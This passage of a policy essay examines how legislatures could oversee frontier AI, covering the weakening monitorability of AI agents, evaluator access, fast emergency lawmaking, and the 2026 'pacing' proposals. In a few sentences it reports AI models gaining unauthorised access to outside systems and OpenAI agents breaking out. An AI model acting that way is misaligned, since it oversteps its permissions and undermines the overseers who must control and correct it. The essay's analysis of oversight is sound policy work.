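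Collingridge still thought people should try to control technology. He advised looking for mistakes early and preferring designs that are easy to change. For example, a hospital that can replace its AI supplier within a week leaves a future government more choices than a hospital built around a single model.

### Who would tell the voters?

Voters depend on company staff and outside evaluators to notice when a model deceives its developers, and then on someone to make it public.

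Companies often monitor an AI agent with a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well this works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If this continues, the public might hear of fewer incidents even as models behaved worse, and wrongly conclude that the models were safe.

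Companies can miss incidents in their own records too. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

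Outside evaluators work under limits that the companies set. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of a catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

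For its November assessment, METR had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean voters have to trust METR's summary of evidence they cannot check. A law could give government inspectors the same access and require them to brief legislators, who could then question the company's interpretation without publishing its secrets.

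### How fast can a legislature act?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. Yet Congress has passed enormous laws in under two weeks.

| Step | Bank rescue, 2008 | Pandemic relief, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | September 20: the Treasury sends Congress a three-page draft | March 19: Senate Republicans introduce a bill |
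| Setback | September 29: the House rejects a longer version, 228–205 | March 22 and 23: the Senate fails to advance the bill |
| Senate passage | October 1, 74–25 | March 25, 96–0 |
| House passage | October 3, 263–171 | March 27, by voice vote |
| President's signature | October 3 | March 27 |
| Total | 13 days | 8 days |

Both laws mostly handed out money. The banks and businesses that would receive it wanted it, and officials already knew how to pay it out. Both presidents wanted a law, so Congress did not have to worry about a veto. Everyone could also see the damage in published figures. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell 777 points on the day the House rejected the bank rescue, and the House passed a revised bill four days later. In April 2008, Treasury staff had also written a plan for a banking collapse, called "Break the Glass".

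An AI emergency would frighten legislators just as much, but few of the other conditions would hold. A law to stop training would cost companies and their shareholders money, and those companies would hold most of the evidence. Experts might disagree about whether there was an emergency, and the president might refuse to sign the law.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is a closer comparison in that it gave the government new powers. President George W. Bush signed it three days after its introduction in the House and 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Officials had wanted some of those powers for years, so much of the text was ready when the attacks created an opportunity to pass it. But the law placed little burden on any well-organised industry, whereas AI companies would lobby Congress from the first day.

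### The case against speed

Hurried laws can give governments powers that they later misuse. For years the US government cited the PATRIOT Act to justify the mass collection of Americans' phone records, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act had never authorised it. The Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue would have barred courts from reviewing the treasury secretary's decisions. Congress removed that provision during the 13 days, so even a short debate was useful.

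Emergency powers are also hard to take back. A 1976 law let Congress end a national emergency without the president's consent, but after a 1983 Supreme Court decision, the president could veto the attempt. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament withdrew that power in June but made it easier for the government to declare a new health emergency.

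Power over AI would be especially tempting to abuse. A president who could halt AI systems for safety reasons might shut down services that political opponents relied on, or take over the most capable model and use it to stay in office. If the evidence were secret, it would be hard to prove that the danger was invented. Companies could also exploit the rush, because legislators with a week to write a law would have to get much of their technical advice from the industry.

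### Deciding before the emergency

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by settling the rules while there is still time to argue about them.

**Automatic triggers** take effect when a measurement passes a set level. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. This works because nobody disputes the index. Measures of AI danger are much less certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law with triggers would therefore have to name someone other than the company to decide unclear cases, and specify whether work must stop in the meantime.

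**A standing regulator** can act without waiting for a new law. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew off one flown by Alaska Airlines. An AI regulator with inspectors inside the laboratories and the power to halt training could react as quickly. But the FAA had been slower than China's regulator to ground another 737 MAX model after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators also found that it had left too much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would be just as likely to depend on the companies for expertise.

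Expiry dates make legislators vote again if they want to keep a law. Britain's Coronavirus Act took six days to pass in March 2020. Most of its powers were to lapse after two years, and members of parliament could vote on them every six months. The US Congress also put expiry dates on many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, then made most of those permanent in 2006. For AI, expiry dates suit powers to seize or shut down systems, but they would be a mistake for testing duties because companies could wait for the duties to lapse.

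Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in April 2017, and voters approved the change 13 months later. An assembly is too slow for an emergency, but it could discuss beforehand which services people would give up during an AI shutdown. Officials who knew its answer would have less reason to fear the public's reaction.

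### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. A government can bind all the companies to a slowdown. Axios describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept a slowdown that bound all of them but could lose to its rivals if it slowed down alone.

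Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and later proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government control the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely.

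The most concrete part of the plan is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

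The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The accusation is more plausible for audits and risk assessments than for the waiting period, which would set the leading company back most and let others catch up. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers from most requirements, as California's SB 53 does, and letting a regulator set the length of the wait.

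Other critics think the plan does far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop.

Gould and Bostock (2026) quantify this objection in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The calculation uses the same group's forecasting model that failed to predict the recent acceleration, so the exact figures are doubtful.

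Four months is only about a sixth of the time between House elections, but a single 60-day wait is more than four times as long as Congress needed to pass the bank rescue. Legislators could use that wait to stop a dangerous model from speeding up research if a bill was already written and evaluators told them their findings early in the wait.
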